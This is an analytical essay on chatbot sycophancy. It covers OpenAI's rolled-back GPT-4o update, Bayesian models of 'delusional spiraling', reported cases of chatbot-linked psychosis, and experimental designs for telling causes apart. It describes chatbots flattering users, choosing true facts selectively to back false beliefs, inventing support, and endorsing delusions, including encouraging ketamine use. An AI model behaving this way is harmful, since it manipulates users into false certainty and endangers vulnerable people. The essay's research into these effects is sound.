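The best-known change in a chatbot's sycophancy came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed almost anything they proposed. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in early May that it had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One of them used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies as an additional reward. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its tests before the launch had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch checks tested specifically for sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia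 regard OpenAI's account as consistent with their own explanation of how training amplifies agreement.

ChatGPT looked the same before and after the update, and its users presumably had the same biases. Their confirmation bias cannot explain why the replies suddenly became more flattering, or why OpenAI could undo the change by restoring the old model. This is good evidence that the model itself contributes to the flattery.

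The episode is much weaker evidence of harm. OpenAI described how users received the update but did not report whether they came to hold more false beliefs or made worse decisions. The people who complained had also noticed the flattery, so they may have been the least likely to be misled by it. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode cannot show how much the thumbs-up ratings alone mattered.

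### The raters' own bias

Those ratings came from ordinary users, which lends some support to the argument that a flattering chatbot is only passing on human confirmation bias.

Not all of the raters' preference for agreeing answers is confirmation bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia distinguish two reasons why a rater might choose such an answer. The rater may share the user's mistaken belief, which would be ordinary confirmation bias, or may not share it but find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive. In the misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues, the raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. They usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Some may have believed the misconception too, while others may have found a well-written falsehood convincing.

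Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, but they have not tested this. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT is that kind of rating. The conjecture also would not explain the deference that Yao and colleagues found in base models, which no rater had scored.

Training can amplify human bias, so "passing on" is also the wrong description of what it does. In the worked example, raters who favoured agreement 60% of the time produced a chatbot that agreed 88% of the time. A developer who optimised less strongly for the reward, or gave the reward model better data, would have produced a different chatbot from the same human bias.

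Even if all of the model's agreeableness began as raters' confirmation bias, it could still affect a user who has none. Suppose a personnel officer is investigating the office worker's complaint. He has never met her or her colleague and has no view about who is right. He describes the meeting to a chatbot and, to have something to test, suggests that the colleague was taking credit. The chatbot agrees, but it would also have agreed if he had suggested that the colleague was nervous and forgot.

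He favoured neither answer and was willing to hear that his guess was wrong. The only confirmation bias here was the raters', and better rating habits would not help him unless a developer retrained the model. On the confirmation-bias account, an agreeable chatbot should hardly harm a user like him. Whether it does depends on how much weight he gives its agreement.

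## Why a reasoner without confirmation bias can still be misled

Two mathematical models from February 2026 describe what happens when someone like the personnel officer trusts an agreeable chatbot as he would an honest source. Both replace the human user with a Bayesian reasoner, who by definition never skims past a caution or remembers only half of an answer. Confirmation bias therefore cannot explain any false belief this user ends up with.

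### Evidence drawn from the user's guess

In the model by Batista and Griffiths, a user sees initial evidence, forms her beliefs and then tells a chatbot her guess. She chooses her guess in proportion to her confidence in it, so if she is 60% sure of something, she suggests it 60% of the time. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and returns evidence from the real world. The probability of getting evidence d is then p(d | truth). With enough evidence, she settles on the right answer, provided she has considered it.

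A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its evidence from p(d | h\*), where h\* is her guess, so it returns the kind of evidence she would see if she were right. She does not know this and updates her beliefs as if the evidence had come from the world.

Suppose 100 personnel officers each investigate a complaint like the office worker's, and in every case the colleague forgot to mention her. From the complaint alone, each officer thinks there is a 60% chance that the colleague was taking credit. Sixty of them therefore suggest credit-taking to the chatbot, and 40 suggest forgetfulness. The chatbot gives each officer one detail, either incriminating or innocent. The officers believe an incriminating detail would turn up 80% of the time if the colleague were taking credit, and 20% of the time if he were not.

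Because the chatbot follows the guesses, 48 of the first group and 8 of the second get an incriminating detail. Bayes' rule raises those 56 officers' estimates from 60% to about 86% and lowers the other 44 officers' estimates to about 27%. The average across all 100 is still exactly 60%. An honest source would have given an incriminating detail to only 20 officers, and the average would have fallen to 39%.

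The average stays put because the officers get incriminating details exactly as often as they expected. Someone who is 60% sure of credit-taking expects one with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, which is 56%. In general, if p(h) is the belief in a hypothesis h before the reply, then adding up over every possible piece of evidence gives:

average new belief in h = Σ [p(d | h) p(h) ÷ p(d)] × p(d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

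The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule. The p(d) inside it is how often the user expects to see d, and the p(d) outside is how often the chatbot supplies it. The two are equal because users' guesses follow their beliefs, so they cancel. The probabilities p(d | h) then add up to 1, which leaves the original belief, whatever the truth is.

Suppose one of the 60 officers sticks with credit-taking and asks for five details. Typically four are incriminating and one is innocent. Each incriminating detail multiplies his odds by 4 and each innocent one divides them by 4, so his odds rise from 1.5:1 to 96:1, or about 99%. If everyone keeps asking, 60 officers become nearly certain of credit-taking and 40 nearly certain of forgetfulness. The average is still 60%, but most officers are now sure of something false, and the rest are right only because they guessed right. An experiment that measured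 only average beliefs would not detect this change.

The result for the average depends on officers offering each guess in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If all 100 suggested credit-taking because it seemed likelier, 80 would get an incriminating detail and the average would rise from 60% to 74%. Always offering one's favourite guess is the positive test strategy that Klayman and Ha described, so here a human habit and an agreeable chatbot do more damage together. The individual officer's growing certainty does not depend on this habit. Batista and Griffiths then tested the prediction of growing certainty on people, using their version of Wason's number game.

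### A conversation in four steps

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, wanted to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. Their model follows a user through 100 rounds of conversation about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulations, the true answer is that they are. Each round has four steps:

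1. The user states an opinion, again choosing each side as often as she believes it.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it flatters her, reporting whatever would most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent something. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
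4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The chatbot flatters whichever opinion she states, even if she says that vaccines are dangerous in one round and safe in the next. It is not trying to persuade her of either answer.

Each user started out 50% confident of the false answer, and the researchers recorded a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if she ever reached at least 99%. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π, from 0 (an impartial chatbot) to 1 (one that always flatters).

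The first user is naive and takes every reply as honest. She reasons that a fact suggesting danger would turn up 60% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 40% of the time if they were safe, so hearing one multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5. A fact suggesting safety divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of one kind over the other matters. Each reply is weak evidence, but starting from even odds, a surplus of 11 replies suggesting danger brings her to about 86 to 1, just short of 99%, and a surplus of 12 brings her to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

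An impartial chatbot's replies support the true answer over the false one by six to four, so replies supporting the false answer outnumber the others by 12 in fewer than one conversation in 100. Flattery in only a tenth of replies raised that rate significantly. When the chatbot always flattered, half of the conversations ended in a spiral, because its replies no longer depended on the facts and users were as likely to become certain of the false answer as of the true one.

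Some of this harm could come from the inventions rather than the flattery, so Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that invented facts just as often but at random, whatever the user's opinion. It also misled users, but less often than the flattering chatbot at every value of π above zero. A random invention may push the user towards the false answer, but her next message does not make further inventions of that kind more likely.

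The researchers use SycEval to estimate π for leading models at roughly 50 to 70%, though giving in to an objection is not quite the same as selecting evidence to please. The estimate is a good reason to simulate high values of π, but it does not establish that real chatbots have them.

### Flattering with true facts

One remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing things. Chandra and colleagues, in the MIT modelling work that United Nations University described, tested this by letting the flatterer choose between its two facts but not change them. The naive user fell into fewer spirals than before, but from π = 0.1 upwards the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

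Choosing between two facts lets a flatterer support a false answer more often without lying. An impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports the false answer 40% of the time. When the user has just stated the false answer, a flatterer can report a fact that supports it in 64% of rounds, because both facts point to the truth in only 36% (0.6 × 0.6).

If a user states the false belief every time, flattery reverses the direction in which her beliefs drift. Over 100 rounds, an impartial chatbot gives her about 40 replies supporting the false answer and 60 supporting the true one, a surplus of 20 for the truth. A chatbot that always flatters, but only with true facts, gives her about 64 and 36, a surplus of 28 for the falsehood. At that pace, she would reach the surplus of 12 that makes her 99% confident in the false answer after about 43 rounds.

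The simulated user does not repeat herself like this, because what she says follows what she believes. When she is 50% sure, she states the true answer half of the time, and the flatterer can then support it in 84% of rounds. On average, 40% of replies favour the false answer, the same as with an impartial chatbot. Flattery pulls her away from the truth only when she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, which takes three more replies favouring the falsehood than the truth. The flatterer then tends to make her error worse, whereas an impartial chatbot would tend to correct it.

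The researchers gave the chatbot two facts to choose from for convenience, but honesty would restrict it less if it had more facts. With five, it could find one that supported the false answer 92% of the time, and with ten, over 99%. Misleading facts are scarcer on some questions, but even if only one fact in 20 supported the false answer, a chatbot with ten to choose from would find one 40% of the time.

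A biased reader could mislead herself in the same way. If an honest source showed her both facts and she took in only the one she liked, she too would find support for the false answer 64% of the time. But the remedy is different. Teaching the Bayesian user to read more fairly would achieve nothing, because she would have given the second fact its full weight if the chatbot hadn't withheld it.

### Telling the user about flattery

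Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may flatter her but not how often. At first she treats every value of π as equally likely. After each reply, she revises her beliefs about vaccines and the chatbot together. If the chatbot reports dangers whenever she says she is worried and reassures her whenever she says she isn't, she learns to discount its replies.

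On average this worked, but it did not eliminate the risk. Informed users formed roughly accurate estimates of π, and when π was high they mostly stayed near 50% because they had no reliable evidence either way.

| Chatbot | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| **May invent facts** | Raised risk from π = 0.1, reaching 50% at π = 1 | Much lower risk, but raised for π between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| **True facts only** | Lower risk than with invention, but raised from π = 0.1 | Lower risk than the naive user's, but raised from π = 0.2 |

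"Raised" here means significantly above the rate for the same user with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented facts was most likely to mislead an informed user when it flattered her moderately. Once π reached 0.6, the risk fell, because she could quickly tell that the replies were following her opinions. A chatbot limited to true facts misled the informed user more often than the one that invented them. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selective truth is harder for her to detect.

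A reasoner without confirmation bias can still be misled through what economists call Bayesian persuasion. For example, a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A thorough investigation would lead her to convict only the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor chooses a test that flags all 30 of them and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows how the test works, correctly concludes that a flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts all 60. She convicts 30 innocent people despite reasoning correctly from the evidence she was given.

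The informed user can still be misled because she does not know π. Suppose she knew that a chatbot restricted to true facts always flattered her. It would find a fact to support her 84% of the time if she was right and 64% of the time if she was wrong, so agreement should multiply her odds of being right by only 1.3. A contradiction would mean that neither fact supported her, so it should divide her odds by 2.25. If she updated this way, she would drift towards the truth whatever she said, and faster than with an impartial chatbot, because she would learn something about two facts from each reply instead of one.

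The informed user's risk is also small in absolute terms. By a standard result in probability theory, a Bayesian who starts at 50% with an accurate picture of her source has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. The informed user's picture is accurate if all values of π are equally likely, so this limit applies to her average risk across those values. Her risk at some values can be higher. By comparison, the naive user's risk reached 50%. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining increases are small, but they quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

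### Whether this is only gullibility

Failing to allow for a biased source is a familiar human mistake, and the naive user makes it in every round. Theorists of persuasion already model this mistake. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), for instance, distinguishes a naive receiver, who ignores that someone selected the information, from a sophisticated one, who takes the selection into account. A defender of the confirmation-bias account could say that both models merely replace one human failing with another.

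The informed user is the best reply, because flattery can still raise her risk even though she does not make the mistake. But her risk is much smaller, so most of the harm in these simulations does depend on the user trusting the chatbot too much. Defenders of the separate-harm account therefore have to show that real users are closer to the naive user than to the informed one, which they cannot do with mathematics.

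Even so, the naive user's mistake differs from confirmation bias. If the chatbot contradicted whatever she said, she would trust it just as much and keep moving away from her own guesses, whereas someone with confirmation bias would resist. The two mistakes have the same effect only when the source agrees with the user, so an agreeable chatbot makes them easy to confuse.

A later model does make the harm depend on the user's attitude to flattery. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) multiplies how strongly the chatbot echoes the user by how much she loves flattery. The product pushes her belief away from an undecided midpoint, while her natural scepticism pulls it back. In the simplest version, if her scepticism has a strength of 1, an echo of 1.5 will trap her if her love of flattery is 0.8 (a product of 1.2) but not if it is 0.6 (a product of 0.9).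 If she has no love of flattery, the product is zero and no amount of echo will trap her.

This is the amplifier account written as an equation, but the researchers assumed the multiplication, so the equation isn't evidence that the account is true. The model also uses one number for both enjoying flattery and failing to notice it. The naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model gets no pleasure from agreement. She just doesn't know that the chatbot is selecting its replies to suit her, and Ghosh and colleagues would count that as love of flattery too. The two models disagree less than they seem to if we separate enjoying flattery from failing to notice it.

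### The same mathematics for a yes-man

Nothing in either February model is specific to software. If a company director asks an aide about a product launch and the aide shows her whichever of two sales reports she will like more, her chance of hearing support for a bad plan rises from 40% to 64%, as the chatbot user's does. Chandra and colleagues mention Shakespeare's King Lear, the economic theory of yes-men that Canice Prendergast published in 1993, and teenage friends who make each other more anxious by agreeing that everything is terrible. The models therefore give no reason to think that AI flattery differs from the human kind.

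Any difference would have to come from the input numbers. A director who allows for her aide's ambition is closer to the informed user. A user who keeps stating a false belief reaches 99% confidence after about 43 rounds. That many rounds might take an aide several months of meetings, but a chatbot user could get through them in an evening.

### The reported delusions

These simulations show that a user can be misled, but not how often it happens. The simulated user hears about the question only from the chatbot and treats each reply as new evidence. Outside information would change the result considerably. The user who always states the false belief to a chatbot that always flatters her with true facts drifts towards the falsehood by 28 replies per 100 rounds. Coming across one impartial fact elsewhere in each round would reduce that drift to 8, and two would make her drift towards the truth.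 In a real experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, advice from a measurably sycophantic chatbot moved people's choices away from their initial leanings on average.

The cases that prompted the model are far more extreme. According to Chandra and colleagues, an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect the chatbot was flattering them, but their delusions continued. Awareness of flattery therefore protected them less than it protects the simulated user.

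Antena 3's *Când chatbotul devine periculos*, a Romanian report on a Guardian feature, describes an IT consultant in Amsterdam who had never been mentally ill either. He asked ChatGPT to speak as a character from one of his books and came to believe she was conscious. He spent €100,000 on a start-up based on that belief, went to hospital three times and attempted suicide.

By late 2025 the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 such cases. Chandra and colleagues also cite reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits. By March 2026, the first international support group for such users had collected cases from 22 countries, according to Antena 3.

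These figures cannot be turned into a rate, because people who find a support group are not a random sample and others never report what happened. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that over 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. Medical records are a more systematic source. According to BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?*, researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 with documented harm from chatbot use, most often delusions, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. That is fewer than one patient in 1,000, but clinicians may not have asked the others about chatbots or recorded their answers.

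The cause of an individual case is also hard to identify. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 26-year-old American woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chatbot encouraged the idea and reassured her that she was not crazy, but she had also been sleeping too little and taking prescription stimulants. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports a case from London and attributes the psychosis to substance use. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that a psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which then makes their condition worse.

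The research literature adds less evidence than its size suggests. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one used simulated users. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* compiles cases, but one of them is an expert letter that describes no specific patient.

Chat logs at least record what the chatbot said. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. The researchers found markers of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. However, the study had no comparison group of unharmed users, and one of its markers was summarising what the user had just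 said, which ordinary helpful replies also do. The 70% figure therefore does not show that these users were flattered more than usual.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same logs to test whether the users would have become just as deluded whatever the chatbot said. They built a statistical model that predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion, based on who had endorsed one before and how long ago. The model fitted the logs much better when it allowed the chatbot's messages to influence the user's than when influence ran only from user to chatbot. Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that faded quickly, while the chatbot's effect on them was weaker at first but lasted longer.

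This counts against a purely user-driven explanation, but less firmly than an experiment would. Mehta and colleagues could not ethically assign people to a chatbot that encouraged delusions, so they relied on timing. Something missing from the logs, such as a run of sleepless nights, could have affected both the user's and the chatbot's messages. Their labels also describe what people typed, which may differ from what they believed.

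The strongest influence they found was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which neither February model includes. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it. A user who began to have doubts in these conversations may have faced a chatbot that was still defending her old opinion, whereas the simulated chatbots flatter a user's new opinion as soon as she changes her mind.

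## Which comparisons would tell the accounts apart

A chat log records one question and one answer, so it can't show what the user would have believed if either had been different. Experimenters can find out by changing one part of the exchange and keeping the rest the same.

### Three paths from a leaning to a belief

The office worker already suspects her colleague when she opens the chatbot. Her suspicion can affect the answer by shaping the question she types (the question path). If she asks whether he is pushing her out, even an honest tool that sticks to the question will give her a narrow answer.

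Her suspicion can also shape the reply when her question is neutral. She might ask only what could explain his behaviour, but the chatbot has inferred her suspicion from her story or from last week's conversation, and it answers to suit her. This is the answer path. On the reading path, her suspicion affects how she reads the reply, and she dwells on the incriminating half.

On the confirmation-bias account, the harm comes through the question and reading paths, which would both exist without a flatterer. On the separate-harm account, it comes through the answer path, where a mere guess can have the same effect as a leaning, as it did for the personnel officer. On the amplifier account, the user's bias and the answer path each make the other more harmful.

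Ordinary conversation makes the two effects hard to separate, because a loaded question narrows even an honest answer and also shows an agreeable model what the user wants to hear. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found less sycophancy when users asked questions than when they made statements. Answers can also affect later questions. The opinion-reinforcing chatbot that Sharma and colleagues built for their search experiments made people's queries more slanted. Experimenters therefore have to control the question or the answer themselves.

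### Isolating the answer path

One way to tell the accounts apart is to ask a model the same question with and without the user's leaning, then show the two replies to different groups of readers. Researchers who test models already ask questions both ways. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* points out that questions a model gets wrong either way do not distort the comparison, because they add equally to both error rates.

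Conlon and Schwardmann used 60 fixed opening messages, two for each of 30 decisions, one leaning each way. In its first replies, their ordinary chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when the message leaned toward the side that consideration supported. In full conversations with participants, the difference was 29 points, so most of the slant appeared even without the participants' wording.

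Such a gap may not be flattery, because Shapira and colleagues found that models often move towards a claim no matter who makes it. Researchers therefore also need a prompt in which someone other than the user holds the view, like the one Atwell and colleagues used.

An experimenter could also have a chatbot write tailored replies to 100 users, then shuffle the replies so that users read ones written for someone else. As a group, the users would still read the same slanted arguments and compliments, but the slant would no longer be tailored to each reader's view. If tailoring causes the harm, shuffling should reduce it.

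Leung and Urminsky did something close to this with a search engine they built. They had 674 people name a food or drink and write their own search term. Whatever the term, the engine returned results about either the health benefits or the health risks, chosen at random.

An answer can ignore the user's views and still be dishonest. In the computer simulations by Chandra and colleagues, random inventions still misled the simulated users, whereas the random number sequences that Batista and Griffiths showed to real participants all fitted the true rule. Comparing tailored answers with randomly slanted ones shows how much harm the tailoring does, while a comparison with honest evidence also includes what the user would have learned from the truth.

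### Isolating what the user does

Randomizing whether the AI agrees also helps in studying how people's own bias affects the way they read its replies. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the AI supported a participant's initial belief half of the time and opposed it the other half, regardless of how the participant felt about the topic. If people accept the supporting replies and dismiss equally good opposing ones, the bias is their own. Some of that dismissal may be reasonable, though, if they had good evidence to begin with.

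People who use web search can still bring their bias to what they ask and how they read the results, but no chatbot tailors a reply to them. If they end up as misled as users of a sycophantic chatbot, the flattery probably added little. But search differs from chat in other ways. The web searchers studied by Sharma, Liao and Xiao saw a list of titles with the first 200 characters of each article, while the chatbot users got a written summary. A fair test therefore also needs a group that uses a neutral chatbot.

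Comparing people who consult an AI with a no-chat control group measures the total effect of the consultation, good and bad, but doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants which way they leaned before assigning them to a chatbot or to none, so the chat could not have influenced the stated leaning. People who chat also get more time to think, so *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on spoken conversations about feminism, gives the control group a reflection exercise.

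People with no prior view have no leaning to distort their questions or their reading. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, recruited 1,137 US residents who had no strong opinion on topics such as fracking, and had them use a search engine whose rankings the experimenters had biased in a chosen direction. A sycophantic chatbot can only agree with a view that the participant expresses, so the experimenter would have to assign each participant a guess. Half could ask whether the colleague took credit and half whether he forgot. An impartial chatbot would have to answer the same questions for comparison, because Leung and Urminsky's assigned search terms made beliefs diverge without any flattery.

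Researchers could instead measure people's confirmation bias beforehand, perhaps by having them rate two studies with opposite findings, and see whether the most biased participants suffer most. This is weaker evidence because researchers can't assign people a level of bias, and the more biased participants may also know less about the topic. The bias also varies with circumstances. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, lists the credibility of the advice and the ambiguity of the symptoms among the factors that affect it. People's scores on one topic may therefore not predict their bias on another very well.

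The table shows what each account predicts in its pure form. "Harm" means greater confidence in something false.

| Comparison | Confirmation-bias account | Separate-harm account | Amplifier account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model sees the leaning, or does not** | Little difference | More harm if it does | More harm if it does, especially for biased users |
| **Own tailored answer, or someone else's** | Little difference | More harm from own | More harm from own, especially for biased users |
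| **Sycophantic chatbot, or own search** | About equal harm | More harm from the chatbot | Much more harm from the chatbot for biased users |
| **Sycophantic chatbot, or no chat** | Harm only to biased users | Harm to most users, unless useful information outweighs it | Most harm to biased users |
| **No prior view, guess assigned** | Hardly any harm from flattery | Harm from flattery | Less harm from flattery than to people with a leaning |
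| **Bias measured beforehand** | Harm rises with bias, whichever model people use | Flattery does similar harm at every level of bias | Harm rises faster with a sycophantic model |

The table omits experiments that label the same text as human or AI, because they test whether AI flattery differs from human flattery and do not separate these accounts. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* shows how to run such a test in a live conversation. Participants debated a chatbot labelled as either human or AI, and the researchers put the replies through the same paraphrasing and checking in both groups. A label test cannot show what happens when one source flatters more often than the other, or is available all night.

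### An invented two-by-two experiment

Testing the amplifier account requires an experiment that varies the question and the model together. Suppose 400 people read a personnel file about the office worker's complaint. The experimenters wrote the file, so they know that the colleague forgot to mention her, but the opening pages make it look likely that the colleague took credit for her work, and every reader leans toward that explanation.

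Half of the participants send a balanced question about what might explain his behaviour, and half ask whether he is taking credit. Within each half, some get an impartial model and others get a sycophantic one that knows their leaning whichever question they send. The numbers below are invented and show the change in participants' confidence that he took credit, in percentage points.

| Account | Balanced question, impartial model | One-sided question, impartial model | Balanced question, sycophantic model | One-sided question, sycophantic model |
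|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirmation-bias** | −4 | +8 | −4 | +8 |
| **Separate-harm** | −4 | −4 | +8 | +8 |
| **Both causes, no amplification** | −4 | +2 | +4 | +10 |
| **Amplifier** | −4 | +2 | +4 | +20 |

On the confirmation-bias account, only the question affects the result, while on the separate-harm account, only the model does. If both matter but neither amplifies the other, the one-sided question adds 6 points and the sycophantic model adds 8, so together they add 14, raising the result from −4 to +10.

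The amplifier account differs from simple addition only in the last column. Statisticians call the extra amount an interaction, and calculate it by comparing the effect of the sycophantic model after each kind of question:

(20 − 2) − (4 − (−4)) = 18 − 8 = 10 points

If the effects simply add, the same calculation gives (10 − 2) − (4 − (−4)) = 0. An experimenter who ran only the two cells with one-sided questions could not tell the accounts apart, because confidence would rise with flattery under both.

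Detecting an interaction also requires a larger sample. In an experiment with four equal groups, measuring an interaction as precisely as the model's average effect takes four times as many people.

The choice of scale can create an interaction or hide one. Suppose a one-sided question triples the odds a person gives to the false belief, a sycophantic model also triples them, and the two together multiply them by nine. Someone who starts at 10% goes to 25% with either one and to 50% with both. Someone who starts at 50% goes to 75% with either and to 90% with both. In percentage points, the interaction appears to be +10 in the first case and −10 in the second, even though the causes work the same way in both. Researchers therefore need to choose the scale before they see the results, and odds are the natural choice if each reply is supposed to act as evidence.

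Even a clear interaction could have two causes. A one-sided question might lead the model to flatter more, or the same flattery might have a stronger effect on someone who has just asked one. Letting the model answer freely would measure both effects together, as they occur in real use. Using fixed replies with the same amount of flattery would isolate the effect on the person.

The design also allows people in all four groups to read the answers in a biased way. If the balanced question and the impartial model still left people surer of the false belief, biased reading could be the reason, but comparing the groups would not reveal it.

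### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to have varied both the question and the model's sycophancy and then measured what human users believed. Leung and Urminsky come closest. In some studies they assigned the search terms and left the search engine unchanged, and in others they let people write their own terms and changed the results. They never varied both in one study, and they changed how broad the answers were, not how flattering.

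Some experiments on people vary two factors at once but do not vary the question. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) varied whether an AI's information favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, and whether its tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. Both affected attitudes, but the information had a stronger effect. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) varied whether a chatbot took on the political identity of the participant or of the other side, and whether it agreed with the participant.

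Other studies vary how the user behaves but have no human reader. *SyPS* (2026) rewords prompts, for instance by adding that the user really needs to hear that their view is reasonable, and measures how the models' answers change. For the master's thesis *Large Language Models and Polarization*, Tarimanishvili (2026) ran 1,400 chats with simulated users who had a set level of confirmation bias. The chatbots reinforced users' views more when the users sought confirmation and when the conversation had a supportive framing. The simulated users' opinions could not change, so the thesis measures only the chatbots' behavior.

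Dohnány and colleagues did let simulated beliefs change, and they gave the chatbot six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive, but their study had no human participants either. The amplifier account therefore still lacks its most direct test on people.

### Two traps in reading the results

A gap between people who used a flattering AI and people who used a critical one does not show that flattery did harm. Suppose people who consult nobody rate their willingness to apologise after a quarrel at 50 out of 100, those who get a flattering reply rate it at 48, and those who get a critical reply at 65. Criticism then accounts for 15 of the 17 points between the flattered and criticised groups.

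Scientific American reports that in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the comparison model had instructions to be critical but polite. Such a comparison can still show that what the model says affects people who start with the same views, which is evidence against the purest form of the confirmation-bias account.

Researchers also need to measure accuracy, because greater confidence is harmful when accuracy does not rise with it. If the office worker goes from 60% to 80% sure that her colleague is taking credit, and she is right, the chatbot has helped her. Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers. In Conlon and Schwardmann's objective tasks, for example, people who used the ordinary chatbot became both more certain and more accurate.

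*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with a chatbot, combines confidence and correctness in one score. Confidence counts as positive when a belief is correct and negative when it is wrong, so becoming more confident in a wrong belief lowers the score.

An average of such scores can still miss overconfidence. Suppose someone gets half of a set of yes-or-no questions right and is 70% sure of every answer. After using a chatbot, she still gets half right but is 90% sure. Her gains on the correct answers cancel her losses on the wrong ones, and the average stays at zero. The average squared distance between her confidence and the truth would reveal the problem, rising from 0.29 to 0.41.

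One reason to study flattery with puzzles is that they have a known answer, which real quarrels rarely do. Batista and Griffiths used a number game and recorded separately whether people found the rule and how sure they were. They also checked how confidence changed among people who never found it.

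## Experiments that vary which evidence the AI shows

### A number game with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths ran a version of Wason's game in which 557 people tried to work out a rule from number sequences that GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, gave them. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first. They typed a guess at the rule, rated how likely it was to be right from 0 to 100, and got another sequence. The game lasted three rounds, so each player saw only two sequences from the chatbot before giving a final answer. The rule was that all three numbers were even, so "even numbers going up by two" was too narrow, as it had been in Wason's original.

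Five groups of players each got a different chatbot. If a player guessed that the numbers went up by two, the confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits the guess, and the disconfirming one might offer 2-8-14, which contradicts it. A third chatbot ignored the guess and drew sequences from a prepared list of random even numbers. All three offered only sequences that followed the true rule, so the confirming chatbot could support a wrong guess without showing a false example. The fourth was GPT-5.1 with no instructions about how to choose sequences.

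| Chatbot | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Random sequences** | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| **Disconfirming** | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| **Confirming** | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| **Unmodified GPT-5.1** | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The fifth chatbot had instructions to validate the player's thinking enthusiastically, but none about which sequences to choose. Of its players, 11.8% found the rule. Players were not clearly less likely to find the rule with the extra praise than with the unmodified model, although differences of this size could be due to chance.

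More than 90% of players in the confirming group finished with a wrong rule, and the group's average confidence rose. Among players who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 points with the disconfirming one.

The confirming group seems to have stayed wrong because the chatbot showed them so little contrary evidence. Biased reading does not explain the result well, since nobody had a stake in a guess about even numbers and players took contrary evidence seriously when they saw it. Among those who got random sequences, confidence fell by more than half the scale, which would be unlikely if they had been explaining away whatever did not fit.

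### How far the game's results go

Some of the differences in the table are too small to rely on. If confirming and disconfirming sequences were equally useful for finding the rule, a gap at least as large as the one between those groups would still appear about 14% of the time (p = .143). The evidence that the unmodified chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one is also weak (p = .043, on a test that looked only for a difference in that direction). The gap of 23.6 percentage points between random sequences and the unmodified chatbot is much more reliable, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

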